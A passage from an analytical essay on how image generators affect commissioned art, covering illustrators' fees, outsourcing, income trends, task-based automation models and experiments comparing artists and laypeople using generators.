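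If a picture took 21.5 hours, the midpoint of Christopher Burdett's estimates, Giancola's fee works out at about $47 an hour, the average card fee at $19 to $28, and a colour page in a role-playing book at $9 to $23. Giancola paints in oils, so his actual hourly rate was probably lower. The union minimum for visual development was $53.15 an hour, and freelancers had to cover holidays, equipment and gaps between jobs out of their fees. Advertising paid better than all of these. A creative director who commented on Giancola's article put its fees at three to four times those for *Magic* cards, but in return the client owned everything.

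### How stock pictures and photographs took over commissions

An art director who needs a picture, but not a specific one, can license an existing photograph or illustration from a stock agency. The art director sees the finished picture before paying and doesn't have to wait for a rough sketch. The price can be far below that of a commission because the agency can sell the same picture to any number of buyers. According to Newton and Dhole, the person who made the picture usually gets 15% to 40% of each sale. They add that many online publications had come to rely on stock photographs and embedded tweets.

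Book covers went through a similar change. In Uncanny Magazine's *Something in the Way*, the cover artist John Picacio recalls that science fiction and fantasy were already a "last bastion" for illustrated covers when he got his first cover job in 1995, for an anniversary edition of Michael Moorcock's *Behold the Man*. Around 2000, he saw more and more publishers in that field use less illustration too, which he thinks may have saved them a few dollars and mostly produced forgettable covers. His own career was taking off at the time, and covers paid his mortgage for more than a decade. But he doubted that the next generation could make a living from them, and thought he was probably among the last American illustrators who would.

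Picacio doesn't say what the publishers used instead. Some must have used photographs, since one of the photographers in the 2010 group interviews talked about licensing pictures for book covers for five years at a time. Others presumably used lettering and graphic design alone. Either way, those publishers had decided that the cover of an ordinary novel didn't need a picture made for it.

Photographers fared worse than illustrators in those years. Of the photographers in the British survey, 49% said their bargaining position had worsened since 2000 and 22% said it had improved. Among illustrators, 23% reported a decline and 51% an improvement. Kretschmer and colleagues attributed the photographers' troubles mainly to amateur pictures on the internet, picture libraries and the poor finances of newspapers and magazines. One celebrity photographer said 500 people behind him would do the job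 for half the money.

The illustrators' answers may be too optimistic, because people who had given up illustration weren't there to reply. Still, the contrast makes sense. A magazine could easily find an existing photograph of a worried-looking businessman, but it was much less likely to find an existing drawing that fitted the argument of one article. Stock pictures therefore replaced illustrations where any decent image would do, but not those that had to be about something specific. Image generators can make a new picture about something specific, which stock libraries could not.

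### Outsourcing and the freelance sites

Games studios also bought art in batches from outside suppliers. The studio's lead artist usually settles the style first. If a game needs forty shields, for example, the lead might design four and write notes on their proportions, materials and colours. A supplier in a country with lower wages then draws the other thirty-six, and the lead sends corrections until all forty look as if they came from the same world.

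The client pays either a fixed price for each finished shield or a daily rate for each artist. With a fixed price, the supplier loses money if corrections drag on, so both sides have to agree beforehand on what counts as finished. This is practical for routine work, such as the 27th shield in a set. A daily rate leaves the risk with the client and suits work where the design is still changing, such as deciding what a civilisation looks like. The form of the contract is therefore a rough sign of how standard the work is.

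Some suppliers sold design as well as variations. RocketBrush's *How Concept Art Outsourcing Studios Help Shape Your Project* (2025) describes a process of discussing the game's themes, sketching several options, and having producers and engineers review them before anyone paints a final version. RocketBrush has worked this way for games companies since 2016, but it is advertising its services, so it has reason to stress the creative part.

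Most of the figures on size concern one large supplier, Keywords Studios. In January 2022 it had more than 70 facilities in 23 countries and worked for 23 of the 25 most prominent games companies (Keywords Studios, 2022). Statista's *Annual revenue generated by Keywords Studios from 2019 to 2021, by segment* puts its revenue from art creation at €38.9 million in 2020 and €49.3 million in 2021, a rise of 27%. Art was about a tenth of the company's revenue. In its March 2022 results, the company expected strong demand for art to continue through the year (Keywords Studios, 2022).

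Keywords had been buying smaller studios, so some of its growth may have come from them. Edison Investment Research's *Keywords Studios* calls the competition "very fragmented" and cites the company's estimate that games outsourcing of all kinds, including testing, translation and voice recording, was worth about $5 billion a year. If art had the same share of the whole market as it had at Keywords, it would have been worth something like half a billion dollars, though that is a very rough guess. In Edison Investment Research's *Platform for sustained organic growth*, the company's managers said that games companies already outsourced about half of their spending on the services Keywords offered, and expected the share to reach 70% to 80% within five years, though they had an obvious interest in saying so. None of these figures separates concept art from the modelling and other art that studios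 outsourced.

Small clients could hire abroad without going through a company like Keywords. Rest of World's *The Workers at the Frontlines of the AI Revolution* describes Rafael Rodríguez Deustúa, an illustrator in Guadalajara, Mexico, who advertises on the site 99designs. Most of his clients are American start-ups and small businesses, and he earns more from them than he would locally. The site also runs contests, in which several artists submit designs for a client's request and the client picks a favourite. *The New York Times* had offered cartoonists a similar arrangement.

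A study of eleven freelance sites by the Online Labour Observatory found that India, Pakistan and Bangladesh were among the countries with the most freelancers in 2020, across all kinds of work. The clients were overwhelmingly in the United States, Canada, Australia and Britain. Uma Rani, an economist at the International Labour Organization, told the magazine that even before freelancers on such sites had AI tools, they were doing free assignments and accepting pay cuts to beat their rivals. The article's prices of $15 to $60 a picture are for images made with generators in 2023, so they don't show what drawings cost on these sites earlier. But the competition Rani describes, with sellers cutting prices to win interchangeable jobs, is about as close to a commodity market as commissioned art gets.

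### Artists' incomes before and after 2010

Artists' incomes can fall even when fees hold steady, if they get fewer jobs. The longest series on incomes is British. In Kretschmer's survey, commissioned by DACS, a society that collects copyright payments for visual artists, the median illustrator earned £15,723 from self-employment in 2009/10, when the national median wage was £21,320. Only 66 illustrators stated their income and experience, so the figure is approximate. Across all the visual artists in the survey, 35% had a formal second job.

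CREATe's *New Report* (2024), from the University of Glasgow research centre that Kretschmer directs, repeated the exercise. The median self-employed income of people whose main occupation was visual art was £12,500, a real fall of 47.5% between 2010 and 2023 by the researchers' calculation. The university's announcement, *Research into artists’ earnings reveals falling incomes and significant pay disparities*, gives the fall as 40%, but its figures support the larger number. Income fell from £16,000 to £12,500, or 22% in cash, while British consumer prices rose by nearly half.

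The researchers ran no survey between 2010 and 2023, so the series can't show when in that period the fall happened. They emphasise the pandemic and Brexit. Of the artists they asked, 56.5% had seen demand for their work change after Brexit, and nearly all of those said it had changed for the worse. Image generators are unlikely to explain most of the fall, because the typical income would have had to keep up with prices until 2021, reaching about £20,000, and then drop by more than a third in cash terms within two years. The median also includes photographers, painters and sculptors. Kretschmer says the decline ran "across the board", which suggests that the cause also affected people whose work looked less like a generator's output.

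In American accounts, the trouble began earlier. According to the cartoonist Josh Kramer, in *Editorial illustration*, pay for magazine illustration more or less stagnated from the 1980s, as mass-market magazines lost influence and illustrators became less famous. Kramer freelanced for most of a decade and usually also waited tables or sold cheese. He quotes the foreword to the Graphic Artists Guild's 2003 pricing handbook, according to which freelancers were under pressure to accept lower fees because of a weak economy and the worst advertising slump in 40 years. The commenter from advertising similarly claimed that entry-level jobs for concept artists started at $50,000 to $60,000 a year in the 1990s and still did in 2024. That is one person's recollection, but if it is right, the starting salary had lost about half its value to inflation.

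### Was it a commodity?

The caricaturist Tom Richmond's 2006 post *Sunday Mailbag* is probably the best description of the commodity side of the trade. In about 90% of his jobs, he said, the art director named the budget at the start and moved on to the next illustrator if he refused it. His fees were just reaching the low end of the ranges in the 2001 edition of the Guild's handbook. He thought an ordinary illustrator could only get a raise by finding bigger clients.

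Many other buyers worked the same way. A representative of Frog God Games said in the forum thread *Artists' Pay* that artists usually charge by the size of the picture, and that where a company sets the rates, "the artist will take it or leave it". Stonemaier Games, a board game publisher, has a contract with one blank for the price of a "standard illustration". In Magic Untapped's *An Interview with 'Magic' Artist Matt Wilson*, Wilson recalls that as Magic's art director he once had 80 artists working for him at once. According to the 2014 statement announcing the pay rise at Wizards, Magic had "a huge pool of the world's top talent" to draw on and didn't have to pay more.

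Illustrators were also losing some of their power to charge separately for each use of an image. In the British survey, 37% of illustrators said clients had taken over their copyright more often since 2000, and 5% said less often.

Richmond allowed, however, that illustrators with instantly recognisable work, such as C.F. Payne and Steve Brodner, could dictate their fees. Income also seems to have risen with experience. British illustrators with up to ten years' experience had a median income of £12,000, compared with £24,500 for those with 21 to 30 years, though the more experienced group had only 16 people. The gap is what one would expect if clients value reputation, but it also partly reflects weaker illustrators dropping out.

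Some of the supposedly fixed prices were negotiable. The creative director who commented on Giancola's article also painted for *Magic*, and said he always asked for slightly more than he was offered and had never been refused. Buyers would have had little reason to agree if they could have replaced him at no cost.

Clients also paid for help in working out what they wanted. Deustúa says that many of them struggle to explain it and that he helps them do so. He has loyal customers in Europe and Australia, although they could find someone cheaper on a freelance site in minutes. Kramer considers editorial illustration a partnership between art director and illustrator, in which coming up with the idea is a skill of its own, and he credits the quality of *New Yorker* covers partly to Françoise Mouly, the magazine's art editor since 1993. An art director with a week from first call to finished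 picture also needs to know that the illustrator will deliver on time. Giancola returned to *Magic* through two people who knew his work and trusted him.

In much of the trade, buyers treated one trained artist as a fair substitute for another, but an untrained person couldn't get work at any price. Richmond's art directors could replace him easily, but only with another trained illustrator whose work they already knew. Wizards could choose among thousands of painters because those painters had spent years learning to paint. Repeat clients and famous names made artists less interchangeable at the top, and probably for a larger group in the middle than fee lists suggest, but they didn't change how most buyers priced an ordinary picture.

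Outside the cheapest segments, buyers were used to switching suppliers and setting prices, but the skill needed to make a finished picture was still the main barrier to newcomers. An image generator that supplies that skill could lower the barrier a great deal in magazine illustration, but much less in a film art department, which pays for design as well as finish.

The verdicts below leave out the test for standard methods, which nearly all of this work passed, and cover the other three. They are judgements based on uneven evidence, which is thinnest for book covers and for staff in the games industry.

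| Segment | Could buyers swap suppliers? | Did the price follow the market? | Could newcomers enter easily? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film and animation staff | Partly, within a job title | Union minimum, with a small premium for most | No | Mostly not a commodity |
| Games, original designs | Partly | Probably, through wages | No | Mostly not a commodity |
| Games, outsourced variations | Yes, once the style was settled | Yes, per asset or per day | Only with training | Largely a commodity |
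| Trading cards | Yes, for most cards | Standard fees, more for known names | No | Mixed |
| Role-playing books | Yes | Yes, by page size | Fairly easily | Largely a commodity |
| Book covers | Often, with a photograph or lettering | Unclear | Less and less after 2000 | Commissioned paintings mostly not; the ordinary cover yes |
| Magazines and newspapers | Usually | Yes, except for famous names | At small titles | Largely a commodity |
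| Freelance sites | Yes, except for loyal clients | Yes | Yes | Almost entirely a commodity |
| Stock pictures | Yes | Yes | Yes | A commodity |

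## Economic theory: easier entry or faster artists

Economists who study automation usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks and ask which of them a machine can do. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo did much to develop this approach, and *Tasks At Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) gives a recent version of it. It suits commissioned art well because a commission combines several tasks. An image generator can do the painting in seconds, but the artist may still have to deal with the changes a client asks for.

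### How much faster the whole job gets

Suppose a tool speeds up tasks that take a share p of the artist's hours, and makes those tasks s times faster. The other tasks take as long as before. A job that used to take one day now takes (1 − p) + p/s days, so the overall speed-up, S, is:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If painting takes half of a job's hours (p = 0.5) and the tool makes painting ten times faster (s = 10), the job takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of its former time, so the artist works about 1.8 times as fast. This formula is Amdahl's law, which programmers use to calculate how much extra processors will speed up a program.

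The part of the job that the tool doesn't speed up limits the overall gain. When p is a half, painting a hundred times faster instead of ten raises S only from 1.82 to 1.98, and even instant painting couldn't raise it above 2. Using the tool for more of the job helps far more. If p rises to three quarters while s stays at ten, S rises to 3.1. Whether a generator can also handle the client's corrections therefore matters more to an artist than how quickly it paints.

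### What happens to the total hours

Faster tools don't necessarily give artists more work. Suppose a tool lets artists make pictures S times as fast, their hourly rate stays fixed, and competition makes them pass on the whole saving. The price of a picture then falls to 1/S of what it was. If demand has a constant price elasticity e, clients order S^e times as many pictures. Each picture takes 1/S of the former hours, so total hours change by a factor of S^(e − 1), and rise only if e is greater than 1.

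If S is again 1.8 and the elasticity is 0.5, clients order 34% more pictures, but total hours fall by about 25%. With an elasticity of 1.5, they order 2.4 times as many pictures and total hours rise by 34%. With an elasticity of exactly 1, total hours stay the same.

The jobs from the earlier estimates of artists' hours come out very differently when painting becomes ten times faster:

| Job | Hours before | Hours after | Speed-up | Total hours if e = 0.5 | Total hours if e = 1.5 |
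|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment painting over a lit 3D model | 9.5 | 8.2 | 1.2 | −7% | +8% |
| Environment painting over a graybox | 15.5 | 8.8 | 1.8 | −25% | +33% |
| Fantasy illustration | 21.5 | 7.1 | 3.0 | −43% | +74% |

So illustrators have more at stake than concept artists whichever way demand goes. Elasticity can also change over time. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2018) looks at textiles, steel and cars, where employment grew for decades during rapid mechanisation and then shrank. Demand for textiles was very elastic while most people owned few clothes, and became inelastic once they had plenty.

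These calculations rest on several assumptions, some of them shaky. If artists keep their old fees, clients order no more pictures than before, and the same work takes 44% fewer hours. This benefits a freelancer with a full order book, but when the artist is salaried, the studio gets the saving.

The formula also treats the artist's fee as the client's whole cost. *You are not a horse*, an essay on AI and jobs, gives the example of a restaurant, which hires waiters only because it wants orders taken and customers reassured. A publisher similarly wants a book or a game that will sell, and the picture is one cost among several. Suppose the fee is half the cost of an illustrated page, and the tool doesn't reduce the other half, such as layout and printing. With S = 1.8, the cost of the page falls by 22%. Even at an elasticity of 1.5, clients then order 46% more pages, and the artists' total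 hours fall by 19% instead of rising by 34%.

Artists might also spend the saved time on the same picture. Agglomerations' *The Last Ten Per Cent* calls this the "focus mechanism", in which a person who hands one task to a machine gives more attention to the others and does them better. A concept artist could use the freed afternoon to try ten more layouts for the harbour town. The hours would then barely change, and the client would get a better design for the same money.

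Good measurements of the price elasticity of demand for commissioned illustration are hard to find. The nearest substitute is in *The AI jobs transition framework*, a report for OpenAI by Alex Martin Richmond (2026). Richmond asked the company's GPT-5.4 model how much more of each occupation's output people would buy over two to three years after a 10% price cut. Graphic designers were among the most elastic occupations, which would be encouraging for illustrators if the two trades are alike. But the report describes the estimates as rough indicators, and for teachers the model gave 0.3 to 0.45, while a study of Wisconsin had found 0.72. The response to a 10% cut is also a poor guide to the response to a cut of half or more. Richmond warns that AI could make some kinds of output so abundant that jobs disappear even where demand is elastic.

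### A minimum quality or a multiplier

The hours formula assumes that the same people do the work before and after the tools arrive, so easier entry needs a different model. In a hypothetical example, each person has a score for the quality of their finished pictures, and clients accept any picture that scores 50 or more. An untrained person scores 10, an ordinary professional 60 and a star 90.

Some tools set a minimum quality, raising everyone below a certain level to that level and doing nothing for people already above it. Others multiply whatever skill the user has. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) models an intermediate case, in which a worker of skill x, on a scale from 0 to 1, can solve problems up to a difficulty of x + r(1 − x), where r is the strength of the tool. Everyone closes the same fraction of their distance from the top of the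 scale, so the least skilled gain most.

| Tool | Untrained person | Ordinary professional | Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 60 | 90 |
| Minimum quality of 55 | 55 | 60 | 90 |
| Minimum quality of 85 | 85 | 85 | 90 |
| Multiplier of 1.5 | 15 | 90 | 135 |
| Closes half the distance to 100 (r = 0.5) | 55 | 80 | 95 |

With a minimum of 55, anyone can produce a picture that clients will accept. The professional's lead over an untrained person shrinks from 50 points to 5, and ordinary fees fall towards what a newcomer would charge, which may be nothing if the newcomer is a marketing manager with a spare half-hour. Stars keep their lead and most of their fees if their clients care about the difference between 55 and 90. When the tool improves and the minimum reaches 85, the ordinary professional's skill at finishing a picture earns no premium, and the star's premium starts to shrink too.

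Under the multiplier, the untrained person scores only 15 and is still unemployable. The only new entrants are people who already scored about 34 or more, such as students and serious amateurs. The pay gap between the star and the professional widens because the star's lead grows from 30 points to 45. If the tool also makes stars faster, they can take on more clients, and the weakest professionals lose jobs to better artists rather than beginners. Ordinary professionals can therefore be worse off under either model.

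*Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition* (2024) reports a simulation of a related case, in which human creators compete with generators for an audience. As the generators improve, humans as a group produce less and benefit less, but the average human creator who remains does better, mostly because the creators with high costs have left. In such a market, an average that covered only the remaining creators would look healthy even while the market was collapsing for everyone else.

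*Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) applies the same distinction in a model of the whole American labour market. A tool can augment a task (people do it faster), automate it (capital does it) or simplify it (people need less skill to do it). In the paper's middle scenario for AI progress, the ratio of the 90th percentile wage to the 10th falls by 24%, almost entirely because of simplification. The occupations that gain the most workers are often those whose relative wages fall most.

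Their result depends on who adopts the tools. Less skilled workers have adopted AI more slowly, and when Althoff and Reichardt include the cost of adopting it, the narrowing drops to 15%, and the rise in average wages drops from 28% to almost nothing. They also find that because people learn by doing tasks slightly beyond them, a tool that makes the tasks easier leaves them less skilled later on. A junior artist who never has to struggle with drawing a hand or a cloak may never learn to see what is wrong with a generated one.

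There is some sign of the minimum-quality pattern in wage data. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) found that education raised pay by less where exposure to generative AI was greater, and that this reduction was larger where more people were competing for the jobs. The paper's proposed explanation is crowding, since the tools let more people in and make skilled applicants harder to tell apart. Education is only a rough measure of skill, however, and an especially poor one for drawing.

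### Whether the tool takes the expert part of the job

Neither model explains why earlier tools, such as Photoshop, could save so much labour without opening the occupation to everybody. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) offers an explanation. In its model, each worker has to perform every task in an occupation that a machine doesn't do, so the hardest remaining task determines who can enter. Automating an easy task lets experts spend more time on what they are good at without lowering that barrier, while automating the hardest task removes it.

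Their main example is two kinds of clerk in the United States, both of whom lost routine work to computers between 1980 and 2018. Accounting clerks lost mostly simple bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Their typical real hourly pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Inventory clerks lost the more expert tasks, such as computing prices, and kept the counting and stacking. Their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43, while their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million.

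More recent evidence is consistent with this. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) cites Klein Teeselink and Carey's study of job postings in 39 countries, which found slightly higher wages after ChatGPT's launch for jobs in which AI could do the lower-skill tasks.

Illustrators mostly sell finish, so a generator that supplies it should make them more like inventory clerks. If the generator only paints what a concept artist has designed, concept artists should become more like accounting clerks, with higher pay but fewer jobs. Outcomes could also differ between artists with the same job title. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) shows that when automation changes the mix of tasks in a job, each worker's earnings rise or fall depending on which of those tasks they are good at. A concept artist hired mainly for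 rendering is therefore at greater risk than a colleague who draws badly but is good at designing things like landing gear.

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, make a similar point about Hollywood screenwriters, who welcomed word processors but went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Word processors saved them typing, whereas AI threatened to turn their storytelling skill into a cheap commodity. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson expect AI to automate many core tasks in illustration too. Digital layers and photobashing seem to have helped illustrators much as word processors helped screenwriters, since a client who bought Photoshop still couldn't paint a book cover.

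In Autor and Thompson's model, the wage in an occupation rises as machines take over its easier tasks, then drops suddenly when they take over the last expert task. If that is right, artists' having done well out of earlier tools doesn't show that they will do well out of the next one. But the model's assumptions fit art imperfectly. It assumes that machines take over tasks in order of difficulty, whereas image generators could paint velvet before they could draw a chair with its legs attached. It also assumes that demand for each occupation's output is elastic, which is uncertain for illustration. Finally, it assumes that clients can't separate an occupation's tasks, but an art director who has the idea, picks the image and pays someone for an hour of corrections has done so.

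*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that the basic versions of these models compare the economy before and after, and skip the period in between, when displaced workers may be unemployed for a long time. It also mentions that licensing rules can keep an occupation closed even after the work gets easier, but illustrators have no such protection.

### Pricing a hundred cards

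In August 2022, a competitive card-game player who had helped test and develop such games made the argument bluntly on an internet forum. A card illustration cost $200 to $1,000 and a set needed a hundred or more, so its art cost $20,000 to $100,000. A Midjourney subscription with private images cost $50 a month. If a month was enough, even the $20,000 set had become 400 times cheaper to illustrate.

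Another participant objected that the sum left out the labour of the person using the tool. He guessed that finding the right image takes about half an hour, including failed attempts and time lost switching between jobs. At $50 an hour, a hundred cards would take 50 hours and cost $2,500, or $2,550 with the subscription. He put the saving at 10 to 20 times. He also estimated that an artist spent 5 to 20 hours on a card and charged $20 to $200 an hour.

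Most of these figures agree. Replacing 5 to 20 hours with half an hour cuts the labour by a factor of 10 to 40, and the commissioned set costs 8 to 39 times as much as the $2,550 alternative. His estimate of 10 to 20 times is towards the low end of both ranges. The hourly rates fit less well, because 5 to 20 hours at $20 to $200 an hour would make a card cost $100 to $4,000. If the $200 cards take 5 hours and the $1,000 cards take 20, artists earn $40 to $50 an hour, about what the calculation assumes for the person using the generator.

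The range of 5 to 20 hours may be too low, since Christopher Burdett estimated 11 to 32 for a fantasy illustration. Longer hours would lower the artist's hourly pay but wouldn't change the client's cost, because the client pays per card.

The client's own time does change the comparison. The first participant replied that commissioning also takes an art director's time, because there are sketches to review and long gaps in which the director can forget what the picture was for. The objector partly agreed, but thought much of the work of prompting was closer to making art than to directing it. He and a colleague had also spent 20 to 30 hours on the look of a website, some of it before they had a generator. The table adds these costs one at a time. The hour per card for briefing and checking is a guess, and the 25 hours are included on the assumption that only the generated set needs extra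 work to give it a common look.

| What the sum includes | Commissioned set | Generated set | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees against the subscription only | $20,000–100,000 | $50 | 400–2,000 times |
| Half an hour per card at the generator | $20,000–100,000 | $2,550 | 8–39 times |
| Also an hour of the client's time per card, either way | $25,000–105,000 | $7,550 | 3–14 times |
| Also 25 hours to settle a common look | $25,000–105,000 | $8,800 | 3–12 times |

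This applies the speed-up formula to cost. Even if the generator were free and instant, the set would still cost $5,000 once the client's own hour is counted. But cutting the cost to a third would tempt most small publishers.

Other people in the thread doubted that the generators of 2022 could make a usable set, because the cards have to match in precise ways. A member of one guild, for instance, has to appear in the guild's colours and perhaps wear its badge. The objection was fair then, but generators have since become much more consistent, so a common look is probably easier to achieve now.

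One developer paid far more than $2,550. Game World Observer's *Champions TCG devs pay AI artist $15k per month* reports that the makers of a digital card game, whose art all appears to be generated, were paying one person $15,000 a month for 10 hours of work. That is $1,500 an hour if it means 10 hours a month, or about $350 if it means 10 hours a week. Six months at that salary comes to $90,000, near the top of the forum's range for a commissioned set. The developers may have enjoyed the publicity, and one generous employer doesn't set a market rate, but they evidently thought the person choosing the images mattered.

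The fall in paid hours is worrying for artists as a group. By the forum's figures, a hundred cards used to provide 500 to 2,000 hours of paid work and now provide 50. Publishers would have to order 10 to 40 times as many pictures to make up the difference. No publisher will print a set of 1,000 cards just because the art got cheaper, although people who could never have afforded $20,000 for art might now start games of their own.

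### Why "already a commodity" cuts both ways

If buyers had already driven the price of a picture down close to the cost of making it, a generator can save them less. Suppose a role-playing publisher pays $150 for a full page and spends an hour of its own time, worth $50, on the commission. If it still spends that hour but replaces the artist with half an hour at a generator, the total falls from $200 to $75, a saving of $125. The same change on a $1,000 card illustration saves $975. For the cheapest pictures the saving can disappear, because a $10 stock picture costs less than half an hour of almost anybody's time.

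Barriers to entry were also already lower for cheap work, particularly on freelance sites, so image tools had less effect on them. Econlib's *The Future of Art with AI* goes further and predicts that low-value generated art will flourish without eliminating any jobs, since nobody would have paid an artist to draw much of it, such as jokes among friends. It also predicts that people will still hire artists for pictures they care about, and that job losses will come at the boundary between the two.

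I think this underrates how easy standard work is to hand over. A studio that outsources its 27th shield already has written notes that could mostly go straight into a generator, and someone to check the results. The buyer has no favourite artist to give up, and no audience will ask who painted the shield. A writer on Muddy Colors, the fantasy illustrators' blog, thinks high fantasy and science fiction are the styles most under threat, because so much of that work already repeats the same tropes and tricks.

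Artists doing standard work also have little room to compete by cutting their prices. An illustrator who gets $1,000 for ten hours' work can halve the fee and still make $50 an hour, but one earning $9 an hour on role-playing books would be left with $4.50.

The pay of ordinary professionals looks most vulnerable between these extremes, in trading cards and magazine illustration. The scarcity of trained artists kept fees up there, and a tool that sets a minimum quality removes that scarcity. If this is right, fees should fall furthest in those trades, while at the cheapest end, where fees had little room to fall, jobs should disappear.

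## Controlled experiments with trained artists and untrained people

Experiments can test fairly cleanly whether image generators raise everyone's work to a minimum quality or multiply the skill a person already has, because the researchers decide who gets the tool. They are less realistic than commercial work, since few volunteers will spend weeks on one picture.

### Artists and laypeople with the same generator

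*Expertise Elevates AI Usage* (Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 professional artists, who had worked for 22 years on average, with 49 laypeople matched for education and first language. Everyone used Stable Diffusion XL Turbo, a fast generator from 2023. For each of four pictures, participants had two minutes to write a description of up to 30 words that would make the generator copy the picture as closely as possible. For four other pictures, they had to get an image as different as possible, but the researchers fixed the opening words of the description. The generator returned four versions each time, and the participant chose one.

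The researchers measured how similar two images were using CLIP, a program that turns an image into a list of numbers. A score of 1 means the images are identical. Artists typically scored about 0.9 at copying, and laypeople scored 0.03 lower. In the other task, the laypeople's images were 0.02 closer to the originals than the artists'. The researchers adjusted for the artists' greater experience with generators, so that experience doesn't explain either gap.

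Eisenmann and colleagues describe the laypeople as only slightly behind the artists, but scores also varied little within each group. The standard deviation for copying was 0.032 among artists and 0.041 among laypeople. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen artist would beat a randomly chosen layperson about seven times in ten at copying and about six times in ten at the other task. Artistic training therefore helped, but laypeople would win far more often than they would in a drawing contest.

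The artists wrote longer descriptions and named a style more often. They were no better at picking the best of the four versions, but those versions were nearly the same, so the choice hardly tested the judgement an art director uses to choose among very different pictures.

The researchers also gave both tasks to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that can process images. It copied the pictures about as well as the artists did and outperformed them on the other task, though its images resembled one another more. A layperson could have closed most of the gap with the artists by asking such a model to write the description, so the artists' advantage in this experiment was a skill that software could already supply.

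The copying task also leaves out much of what clients pay for, because participants could see the picture they were aiming at, while an illustrator usually has to work out what it should be. The artists came from the researchers' own professional networks, so they may not be typical of illustrators who work on commission.

### What a better generator adds

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, studied what happens when the generator improves. In December 2023 they asked 1,893 people from a recruitment website to make at least ten attempts at copying a target image within 25 minutes. The targets included marketing pictures and photographs of buildings. The researchers randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2 or the newer DALL-E 3, and participants did not know which one they had. The results were scored with CLIP.

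People with DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher on average than people with DALL-E 2. The researchers ran the descriptions that people had written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3, and scores rose by 0.0084, so the better model accounted for about half of the gain. The rest came from the users, who wrote descriptions 24% longer for DALL-E 3 and built more on their earlier attempts. Those longer descriptions did not raise scores on DALL-E 2, which couldn't follow them.

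Weaker users gained more than stronger ones, as the researchers' mathematical model predicts. In the model, a person of skill s puts effort x into describing a picture to a generator of capacity θ, and the quality of the result is 1 − e^(−θsx). Each unit of effort costs the person k. Someone who stops when more effort is no longer worthwhile ends up with:

Quality = 1 − k / (θs)

Suppose k is 0.1 and two people have skills of 0.4 and 0.8. With a generator of capacity 0.5, they reach qualities of 0.50 and 0.75. With a generator of capacity 1, they reach 0.75 and 0.875, which halves the gap between them. Skill here means skill at writing descriptions, and the model leaves out what a trained artist can do to the image afterwards.

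Moving up one generation of DALL-E produced a gain a little over half the size of the 0.03 gap between artists and laypeople. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different pictures.

Another group in the experiment used DALL-E 3 while OpenAI's GPT-4 rewrote their descriptions without telling them. This removed 58% of the gain from the better model, because GPT-4 often added unwanted details or slightly changed the meaning. GPT-4o did well in the other experiment partly because it could see the target, whereas GPT-4 had only the user's words. A client who can't describe what they want has the same problem with a generator, but an illustrator can ask them questions.

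### Illustrators with and without a generator

The best evidence on acceleration comes from Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*. In August and September 2024, 219 professional and student artists in China each illustrated two passages from well-known novels, with up to 150 minutes for each picture. For the second picture, 168 could use Tiamat, a Chinese generator similar to Midjourney. The other 51 worked without it both times, so the researchers could separate the tool's effect from practice or tiredness. At least five experts scored each picture out of 100 without knowing how the artist had made it. They also scored snapshots taken every 15 minutes from recordings of the work.

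Access to the generator saved artists an average of 24 minutes. Quality rose slightly, by 0.15 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. The 24-minute average includes artists who had access but never used the tool, about 20% according to the *HKU Bulletin* (2026), the University of Hong Kong's magazine. If access made no difference to them, the tool saved those who used it about half an hour.

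In the snapshots, artists using the generator reached 53 points after 15 minutes, a score that took them an hour by hand. Their pictures then improved slowly, while the hand-made ones kept getting better, and after 90 minutes the generator's advantage was no longer statistically significant. The generator made artists four times as fast if the client was happy with 53 points, but barely faster if the client wanted the best picture they could make in two and a half hours. The speed-up formula treats the tool's speed as fixed, but that speed depends on how good the picture has to be.

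Many of the artists with the generator stopped after about an hour. Of those with access, 36% made a worse picture than their first one, and most of these had also spent less time on it. Chen and colleagues call this worse motivation. That seems a bit harsh, because their own analysis found that artists followed much the same rule with or without the tool, stopping when another 15 minutes added little. The tool changed how soon they reached that point. An illustrator whose name will be on a book cover might carry on for longer.

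The experiment also gives some evidence that generators narrow the gaps between trained people. Among artists who worked by hand both times, those who did well on the first picture tended to do well on the second (a correlation of 0.43). Among those who used the generator, the correlation was only 0.13, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The weakest quarter of artists gained most in quality, but the differences between quarters could be due to chance. For an art director who is hiring, a hand-drawn portfolio would be a weaker guide to the pictures an artist makes with a generator than to those the artist makes by hand.

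The participants were closer to juniors than to established professionals. Their average age was 23, and only about a quarter had held a full-time job in art or design. *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* suggests that experience can be a hindrance. In its laboratory experiment, 192 students, 84 of them design majors, made a poster for a rural county in China. The experiment randomly assigned them to have a generator while looking for ideas, while finishing the poster, at both stages or not at all. Three design professionals then rated the posters from 1 to 7.

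At the ideas stage, the generator raised novelty scores by 0.8 to 1.3 points, with about the same benefit for design majors and other students, but it made both groups four to eight minutes slower. At the finishing stage, it still helped the other students, but design majors took 57% longer with it, and their work was no more creative than that of design majors without it. Recordings showed that the design majors using it revised and redid more, which the researchers attribute to the tool interrupting a practised way of working. A field experiment with working designers and a newer generator also found better ideas and slower finishing.

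This seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, who found that artists saved time. One likely reason is that those artists could use the generator whenever they liked, while some of the poster designers got it only after settling on an idea, which they then had to make it draw. A generator saves more time when the artist is willing to accept what it produces.

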